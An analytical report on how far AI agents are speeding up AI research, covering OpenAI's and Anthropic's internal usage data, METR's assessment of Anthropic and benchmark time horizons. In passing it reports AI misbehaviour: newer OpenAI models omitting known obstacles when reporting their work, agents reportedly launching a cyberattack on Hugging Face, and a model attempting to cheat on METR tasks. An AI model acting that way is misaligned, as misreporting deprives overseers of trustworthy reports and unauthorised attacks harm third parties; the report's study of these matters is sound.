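Only the agents that succeeded had an automatic score for each attempt. A stronger model can't explain the successes, since Opus 4.6 succeeded at weak-to-strong training and Opus 4.8 failed to write an acceptable paper. But the experiments also differ in other ways.

| | Open-ended papers | Weak-to-strong training | AIDE2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on an attempt | Written AI reviews with a verdict | Automatic score | Automatic score |
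| Who chose the directions | The agent | Researchers, in general terms | The outer agent |
| What counted as success | A paper fit for a leading conference | A higher score than two researchers reached | A higher grade than the last version |
| Outcome | Both graded papers rejected | 0.97 against 0.23 | Seven improvements in 99 attempts |

The third row may matter as much as the first. A conference paper has to contribute something new that experts consider important, while a method can beat a score of 0.23 even if nobody finds it interesting. The agents might have failed at the papers even if they had been given a score to improve, because the standard was higher.

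The paper-writing agents did get some feedback, but a verdict of "weak reject" is a poor guide to the next experiment because most small changes don't alter it. If a score goes from 0.40 to 0.45, the last change probably helped. This difference is a good reason to think that the score itself mattered. Der Spiegel (2026) makes the related point that self-improvement might stall after one round because AI often can't tell whether what it has made is any good. The AI reviewer in the paper experiment could tell for these two drafts, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate, because Kirgis and colleagues had no good paper to try it on.

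Other evidence shows that an automatic score isn't enough for agents to make good use of long periods of time, and persistence seems to be a separate ability. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, reports that agents from early 2025 did better than human experts on AI research tasks with short time limits but did worse with long ones. RE-Bench, a well-known set of such tasks, scores every attempt automatically, so those agents had feedback but still couldn't make good use of more time. On PostTrainBench, where agents train small models for an automatic score, a person had to keep prompting GPT-5.5 to continue because it stopped before its time was up.

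A score may also reflect the nature of research in general more than the abilities of AI. In Anthropic's later experiment, the safety researchers did far worse than Claude, but Claude could test its ideas and they couldn't. Even experts find untested ideas hard to judge. In a study described in the same review, reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas. After experts carried out both sets of ideas, that advantage disappeared and reviewers preferred the human projects.

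None of these experiments gave the same agents the same question both with and without an automatic score, so they don't cleanly test how much the score matters. The evidence so far fits the view that today's agents need a score to make progress over days of work, but that they also need a sensible direction and something to keep them from stopping. Even then, a high score is useful only to the extent that it tracks the real goal. Anthropic found that a top-scoring method did almost nothing for a production model.

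Wen and colleagues expect designing the score to become the main bottleneck, with researchers spending their time on tests that agents can't easily game. People will probably have to do that work for now, because models did poorly when METR asked them to design tests.

How much agents can speed up AI development therefore depends on how much of the work has a usable score, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much does. Making a model train faster or run more cheaply has an obvious measure. If most progress comes from work like that, agents could accelerate it a great deal without writing a paper that NeurIPS would accept.

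## What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies have records of the everyday work their researchers give to agents, which has not been simplified for an experiment. OpenAI has published the most detail. Its first report, *Research acceleration* (2026), appeared on 6 September, and a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, appeared on 18 November. OpenAI published them because it thinks AI companies should have to track and disclose signs of recursive self-improvement.

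### Agent hours at OpenAI

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI adds up the time its agents spend running and counts every eight hours as a workday. Six agents running in parallel for four hours therefore count as three agent-workdays, even if none of them completes a task. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the 3.1 figure to 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day, including time used by subagents, which other agents launch to do part of a job.

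Until June, the agents ran for less total time than people worked. By October, OpenAI counted 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. This isn't directly comparable with the August figure, because calendar days include weekends. If researchers work five days a week, that is about eight agent-workdays per human workday, so agent time more than doubled in roughly two months.

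Spending rose even faster. The median researcher used a little over $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, while the 90th percentile rose from about $7,000 to $23,000. These figures use the prices OpenAI charges customers, so its own costs may be lower.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. If six people with agents are as useful to a team as ten without, each person with agents does the work of about 1.7 people without them. This is close to the result of METR's survey, in which technical workers thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The true figure could be lower, because a team that loses 40% of its people usually loses less than 40% of its output, and because the question was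 hypothetical and respondents did not actually have to give up any colleagues.

### How often the agents finish the job

From March to October 2026, the share of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% among tasks that would have taken a person an estimated two to four hours. Among tasks estimated at four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify records of real work sessions by whether the task had succeeded. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which may have favoured work with a clear test, such as repairing a program, over work such as interpreting an experiment, where a mistake can go unnoticed for months. The report also counted a task as successful if a person had stepped in to help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour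 tasks.

Success without help also depended heavily on the kind of work:

| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments in which models train or take tests | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Cunningham and colleagues expected AI to help most with making finished models run faster, because that work is easy to check. At OpenAI, agents did worst on closely related code. They might still be useful for it, because a quick test could pick out a successful attempt from several failures. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance of success, four attempts would produce at least one success 68% of the time. But attempts by the same model aren't independent, and METR found that GPT-5 failed some tasks every time.

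OpenAI warns that part of the overall improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. Suppose a team gives its agents equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks, with the success rates in the table. The combined rate is 52%. If monitoring grows to four fifths of the tasks, the combined rate rises to 68%, though the agents are no better at either kind of task. Monitoring and technical help grew notably at OpenAI between January and August. Researchers also began to delegate more ambitious work, which would lower the success rate, so the net effect is unclear.

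TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. This problem may be getting harder to spot, since OpenAI found that its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A classifier that relied on an agent's own account would count some of those tasks as done.

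### Interns, researchers and ideas

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set a year earlier. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so a system can meet it by sometimes completing multi-day tasks under human direction, even if it fails most day-long tasks when working alone.

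OpenAI's next goal is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Under human supervision, this system would advance both deep learning, the technology behind current models, and alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. Its advances would allow further rounds of improvement. Jack Clark expects AI systems to go further by the end of 2028 and build their own successors fully autonomously. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, and that its reporting shouldn't be read as an intention to pursue it.

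People still supply most of the important ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) describes what researchers told OpenAI about its two latest flagship models. The researchers responsible for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) attributed every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea but couldn't get it to work well until Codex suggested a change.

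For both models, researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring said that people had come up with every idea they named. These accounts rely on memory, and it is hard to tell afterwards who had an idea in a long conversation. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

In OpenAI's usage data, high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text the company's agents produce. This doesn't show that people set the direction, because planning would be a small share of the text even if agents made every decision. Deciding which of two experiments to run takes a sentence, while programming one may take thousands of lines.

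OpenAI also rates its models' ability to improve AI in the safety documents it publishes at release. According to the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public that meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Sol does not meet the threshold.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework defined a "High" rating as the equivalent of giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. The rating is therefore about the quality of assistance. Full automation of AI research falls under the next level, "Critical". Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that METR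 judged in June that an earlier OpenAI model had not reached that level.

### Code at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code. The 80% figure covers lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The remaining lines include output from other automatic tools, so people write less than 20% by hand. Executives have estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code that never reach the shared codebase.

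The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The company doesn't reward people for writing more lines, so the increase isn't a response to incentives. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, though not all agreed.

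In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR found that developers overestimate such gains. The poll asked about projects people would have worked on anyway, which avoids the common exaggeration of counting time saved on work that no one would have done without AI. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but the company would never have spent that long on it.

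Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May, up from 26% six months earlier. This figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46% because the two companies measure different things. Anthropic has another copy of Claude judge whether a session clearly succeeded without corrections, and it groups tasks by how well the engineer specified them, while OpenAI groups tasks by length. In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days. Nobody told Claude how to find the fault, though it was easy to check whether the crashes had stopped.

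Anthropic also tried to test Claude's judgement directly. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the two choices. Opus 4.5's choice beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's beat it 64% of the time in April 2026.

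The human choices were easy to beat because the moments were selected to be ones where people went wrong. In a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been a good one, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If researchers went wrong at one moment in ten and chose well at the rest, a model that scored 64% on the first kind of moment and 20% on the second would have the better suggestion about 24% of the time overall. The improvement from 51% to 64% is still informative because both models were tested on the same moments.

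### Google's smaller claims

Google has also described how its staff use its models. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that thousands of Google employees use Gemini 4 Argon, which the company announced in September 2026. The model found ways to free more than 300 tebibytes of memory in the systems that monitor Google's data centres. Agents running on it are helping to translate large programs, some with more than 800,000 lines, into the programming language Rust.

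Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though it also finds that some components of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. OpenAI, however, thinks agents are meaningfully accelerating its research. These positions differ less than they seem to, since a company can speed up several parts of its research without releasing better models much sooner.

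Incentives may also affect the ratings in safety reports, since a high rating leads to demands for stricter safeguards and so gives a company some reason to look for a low one. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the safety report, Zvi complains that the report often presents scores without making clear what they mean.

### Why activity isn't research speed

Writing code is only one part of research. If coding used to take half of a project's time and is now eight times as fast, the whole project is only about 1.8 times as fast. The extra code may also be less useful. Programmers saved about one billion sets of changes on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, in 2025. By mid-2026 they were on pace for 14 billion a year, but few people, if any, would say software was improving 14 times as fast.

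Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, rather than from sudden insights. It says Claude does this kind of work well. Even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, the company argues, people could spend nearly all their time choosing them, and each person could direct far more work. This is a good reason to expect some acceleration, but it doesn't establish how much, and Anthropic acknowledges that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

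More experiments don't necessarily mean faster progress. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026, but its compute had also grown significantly since 2025, so people might have run more experiments even if agents had not improved.

August was also an unusual month. In July, OpenAI had paused part of the training of its newest models after its agents reportedly launched a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). On 7 August, it restricted work on Astra further because of the model's possible hacking abilities. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. An experiment on an older model counts the same as one on Astra, so the number of experiments can reach a record while work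 on the best model slows down.

Between January and September, the human effort that OpenAI recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77%, the largest increase of any major research area in absolute terms. Much of that work may make models safer without making them more capable.

Measuring results would avoid these problems. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the ECI. Epoch AI estimates that leading models have improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's pace is 17% faster, a small difference compared with the 11-fold rise in agent time, and the two estimates cover different periods. But METR (2026) points out that such measures lag behind the research, because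 an improvement shows up only once a finished model contains it. Most of the increase in agent time came after May 2026, too late to have had much effect on many of the models in the comparison.

All these figures come from companies that decide what to publish. METR warns that reports of AI's contributions favour successes, which makes them hard to generalise from. The figures also help to sell products. OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, an essay about what businesses can gain from AI, cites the company's 3.1 agent-workdays as an example. But OpenAI also published less flattering findings, including the 25% success rate on serving code and its researchers' view that people had most of the main ideas. Naam criticises Anthropic for publishing much less detail about how its models perform on real research tasks.

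### Real tasks and benchmark horizons

Naam bases his case against benchmark forecasts on records from both Google and OpenAI. He puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure was adjusted upward to account for impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from benchmarks are about six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long).

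The benchmark figures in this comparison are uncertain. The long horizons come from converting ECI scores using a rule of thumb that every five points doubles the 80% horizon. Epoch's interval for Gemini 3 Pro was about seven points wide, which corresponds to a 2.6-fold difference in horizon under that rule. Measuring horizons directly has not become easier. Buntz reports that METR's 50% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers neither figure robust.

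The tasks also differ. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's time estimates assume such an expert, the 33-fold gap could shrink to about threefold. Naam knows about this difference and regards the rest of the gap as evidence that real work is messier than benchmarks.

His choice of an 80% success rate matters as well. METR's S-shaped curve can turn OpenAI's two success rates into rough horizons, if 2.8 and 5.7 hours stand for the two ranges of task length:

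| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research tasks, March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| OpenAI's research tasks, October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |

The 80% column is less reliable because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. Still, it agrees with Naam's 16 minutes and with his finding that this horizon has grown slowly. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in the same seven months, doubling about every five months, a rate between METR's older and newer trends. It grew faster than the 80% horizon because the agents improved most on long tasks, which flattened the curve.

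Which horizon matters more depends on how much checking people do. A researcher who can quickly spot a bad result gains a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time. An unsupervised agent that must get ten steps right, with an 80% chance at each, succeeds only 11% of the time. Naam's figures are therefore stronger evidence against fully autonomous research in the near future than against rapid gains in research that people supervise.

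At a 50% success rate, OpenAI's agents in October 2026 did about as well on real research tasks as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks 14 months earlier. If that delay stayed constant, forecasts based on benchmarks would come true about a year late. Naam thinks the gap is growing. If benchmark horizons double every four months and real-task horizons every five, the ratio between them doubles every 20 months. At 80% success, the ratio grows much faster. OpenAI's real rate of improvement is also uncertain, because researchers delegated different tasks in March and October. Giving October's agents a sample of the March tasks would show how much of the gain came from better agents.

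## An outside assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

AI companies decide which of their records to publish, so the most useful check on their figures comes from an outsider who has seen the unpublished records. METR had this kind of access at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November.

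METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. According to thezvi, METR could see test scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute in each area, headcount, spending on agents, and which staff had produced which advances. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive.

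In return, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether the report's findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and its findings did depend on material that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative but left the main conclusions intact.

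### A steeper line since October 2025

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Press accounts present the uncertainty in this estimate too precisely. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times the earlier rate, and 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives the same range. As quoted by thezvi, METR wrote that it "would not be surprised" if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This wording does not make those numbers limits or give a probability for the range, and it reflects the view of most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project.

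The 95% interval often quoted with this estimate comes from a narrower result, a measure of acceleration in Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes Anthropic's version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. To detect acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then divide the second slope by the first. With the break at October 2025, METR got a ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

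The ratio depends a good deal on which models go into the calculation and how the analyst does it:

| Version of the estimate | New rate compared with old | Months of old progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, with new unreleased models | 1.9 | 23 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, in its safety document for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | 20 |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 | 17 |
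| Lowest and highest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |

Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the old rate was higher than it appeared and 1.9 exaggerates the change. For example, if the new rate is 19 points a year, correcting the old rate from 10 to 13 would lower the ratio from 1.9 to about 1.5. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the mixed figure is the less reliable one.

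Most of the evidence that the faster pace has lasted comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. An outsider who tracked every release could have attributed the recent gains to a single jump at Mythos Preview, without seeing the three further models that suggested otherwise to people at Anthropic.

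### What else could have caused it

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration at Anthropic, perhaps about 80%. It could not compare the company with an identical one that did not use AI, so the case for AI's role depends largely on whether anything else could have caused the acceleration.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Anthropic was using far more compute every year, but steady growth would have contributed equally to the old slope and the new one. Compute could have made the slope steeper only if its growth rate had risen, and METR found no such rise.

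A hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough is harder to rule out. According to 80,000 Hours, any of these might have started the acceleration, but they can't account for how long it has lasted. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. The case that AI caused the acceleration is therefore weaker for its start than for the months that followed.

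The argument from persistence isn't conclusive, because the gains from one breakthrough can continue for years. For example, developers have been scaling up reinforcement learning since 2024, and some of its benefits arrived long after the idea. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks reinforcement learning made progress easier for reasons mostly unrelated to extra research effort. METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and may have addressed this objection, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

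Most of the remaining direct evidence is what staff told METR. In informal Slack polls, those who used the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. In interviews, staff said that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

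AI's contribution is somewhat smaller than the headline doubling. If AI supplies 80% of the extra speed, progress without it would run at 1.2 times the old rate, and AI multiplies that by about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also arrives at 1.7. But both of METR's numbers are uncertain, and both could be too high. If the true acceleration were 1.3 times and AI caused only half of the increase, AI would be speeding up progress by about 13%.

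Even the full 80% wouldn't all come from better software. Agents run on chips, and Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. METR excluded a faster rise in the compute used for *training*, which is separate from the compute that runs thousands of agents. If the company had kept the same chips since October 2025, its better models could have helped much less.

### Why twice the progress takes more than twice the labour

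An overall doubling implies a much larger increase in research work, because AI assistance speeds up only part of what drives progress. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that it doesn't directly give Anthropic more chips or data. Linch compares this to the atomic bomb, which the physicists at Los Alamos couldn't have finished in half the time just by thinking twice as fast. (They also had to wait for uranium and plutonium.)

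Tadepalli's figures give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Tadepalli credited 46% of the growth in time horizons to better algorithms and the other 54% to more training compute. Suppose the same split applied at Anthropic before October 2025. Since compute didn't start growing faster, it still supplies 0.54 of the old pace, and algorithms have to supply the rest:

0.54 + 0.46 × (speed-up in algorithms) = 2

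The speed-up in algorithms is about 3.2-fold. Achieving it would take 3.2 times as much research labour if researchers worked in parallel without any waste, or about ten times as much if each doubling of labour raised the pace by only 41%, as in the earlier example of researchers getting in each other's way.

Sustaining the faster pace is harder still, because ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. In Jones's equation, efficiency can keep growing 3.2 times as fast, counted in doublings per year, only if research labour also grows 3.2 times as fast. Tadepalli put the growth in AI companies' staff at 2.4-fold a year, so total research labour, from people and AI together, would have to grow about 16-fold a year.

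METR was aware of this problem. In a text that appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, it calls a clear acceleration surprising because, given diminishing returns and the dependence on compute, this would probably require a remarkable increase in other inputs. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected such an acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

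It is somewhat reassuring that METR's estimate went against its own expectations, but a surprising result is also more likely to be a mistake. The 12-fold gain that staff reported in polls would roughly account for the tenfold increase in labour used in the calculation. This would be good supporting evidence if METR trusted the polls more.

### Reasons for a lower or higher figure

Anthropic's index favours tasks whose results are easy to verify, which are also the easiest to train on. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned the gains may be limited to work that a program or a language model can grade. METR's later tests of public models lend some support to this warning, since the models did worse on work that required judgement. Anthropic could have doubled its rate of progress on checkable tasks while its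 models' ability to choose a research direction improved at the old pace.

METR also thinks Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Some of the doubling would then be a return to normal, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this, because its models have recently improved only 17% faster than Epoch's estimate for leading models. But the comparison is weak evidence, because the two companies use different internal indexes and different baselines.

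The estimate could also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again. A fit with two straight lines has only one bend, so if progress is still speeding up, the second line averages over the past year and understates the current rate. METR adds that automating more of the research could speed progress further, and that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

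The report's timing was awkward because Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes the sale as possibly the largest of its kind ever. Evidence of fast progress might attract investors, but evidence that a company may lose control of its product might not. Anthropic invited METR, supplied the data and decided what the public could read. METR is funded by donations and formed its own conclusions, but it couldn't examine evidence Anthropic had chosen not to collect.

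### What Anthropic told the public

METR had already reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion (METR (2026)). Anthropic had cited a survey of how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and coarse questions, and partly because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it doesn't apply to Mythos Preview.

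The May review also criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. By November, METR believed this was happening at Anthropic.

Anthropic published its next risk report in August. According to Benzinga (2026), the company's public position was that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic was less confident in this view than before because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement.

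METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. "Not yet twice as fast" was consistent with the private estimate, but readers of the public report could not tell whether the company meant 1.2 or 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

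The difference between 1.97 and two matters in practice because, according to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic has committed to taking specific steps by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. These include making its models harder to steal and monitoring its own AI development closely. In August Anthropic said it hadn't reached that point.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared alongside the main assessment, agrees that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the warning line. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, concluded from her colleagues' evidence that Anthropic had crossed it by the time of the November report. Whether the line was crossed depends partly on which acceleration counts, because METR's central estimate reaches two only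 if it includes the acceleration that AI didn't cause.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his full statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, he gave two reasons for them: the details are commercially sensitive, and publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it hard to say how much AI was speeding up the research.

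The second reason has some merit, since competitors would benefit from knowing which uses of AI help most. But it is a weaker reason for withholding the size of the effect, and Anthropic's redactions also limited how precisely METR could report its estimates. METR says the public now has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. That is uncomfortable because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so another team with the same documents might have reached a different estimate.

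thezvi supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let some outsiders check the reasoning without giving it to competitors. On 5 November McCandlish also promised a report from the company within weeks, with its own analysis of the speed of progress and its position relative to its scaling policy. Scores for the three unreleased models, and a breakdown of the 80%, would do more to settle the question than another overall estimate.

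### The next twelve months

METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments. Some coverage shortened this to "no bottlenecks", which is too strong. METR's understanding of the possible limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis of these limits.

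Davidson separates two conclusions that people have drawn from the report. He has become much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, because models are already better at it, and improving faster, than he had realised. He is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Additional research labour roughly doubled Anthropic's speed without causing a shortage of compute for experiments, which Davidson thinks rules out the strongest claims about such a shortage. A shortage could still slow progress later, which he always considered more plausible.

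The test was also easier than a test of a software intelligence explosion would be, because Anthropic's growing stock of chips gave its researchers and agents more compute for experiments every month of the period. METR's forecast likewise concerns a company that will probably keep buying chips.

Davidson also has an argument for people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration. If progress did become faster, and extra labour from AI doesn't explain it, then research effort must have produced more progress than expected. Those higher returns to research would also make the feedback loop stronger. The argument works if the higher returns last. If they came from a method like reinforcement learning whose easy gains are running out, they are little evidence of the returns that a future AI workforce would get.

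Others changed their forecasts more sharply. Lifland and colleagues had been divided, and even the most bullish gave only a 50% chance that AI would replace human AI researchers before 2029. Five days after METR's report, all of them forecast that it would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance for 2027 below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also asks why anyone needed METR's report before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own pace.

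## How agents perform on open-ended goals

METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast applies to well-specified tasks, but the claim that AI is becoming autonomous also covers open-ended goals.

Autonomy on open-ended goals requires at least four abilities that testers can measure separately. An agent has to work for a long time without help, choose its own intermediate steps, notice and fix its errors, and keep to the goal the person intended. A script that copies files all night has the first ability but none of the others.

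A long time horizon is good evidence only that an agent can do a lot of work without help. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite end, so the agent has a fairly narrow choice of steps and little room to misunderstand the goal. A pass also shows only that the final result was right. Suppose two agents attempt a 100-step task and fail if they leave any mistake unrepaired. The careful agent makes a mistake in 0.7% of its steps and never repairs one. The careless agent makes ten times as many mistakes but repairs nine out of ten, because failed tests reveal them. Both succeed about half the time, so they have the same time horizon. If the careless agent can't find its mistakes on work without such tests, its success rate there falls below 0.1%, while the careful agent still succeeds about half the time.

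A time horizon may also fail to show whether an agent kept to its goal. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol changed more than 20-fold depending on how METR counted cheating in the same work.

### The Remote Labor Index

The broadest test of agents on commissioned work is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It contains 240 projects that professionals had already completed. Most of these professionals were freelancers who sold samples of their past work. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, video animation, audio production and data analysis. Half took more than 11.5 hours to complete, and the median price was $200.

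An agent gets the same brief and files that the professional had. Three judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards. Open-ended goals have no fixed test, so the study relies on the judges' overall verdict instead. These verdicts seem fairly consistent, since the judges agreed 94% of the time.

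In October 2025 the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Those six made up only 1.2% of the total price, so Manus mostly succeeded on cheaper work. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a 41.3% success rate for Fable 5.2.

| Agent or model | Results published | Success rate | Projects out of 240 |
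|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | about 21% each | about 50 each |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

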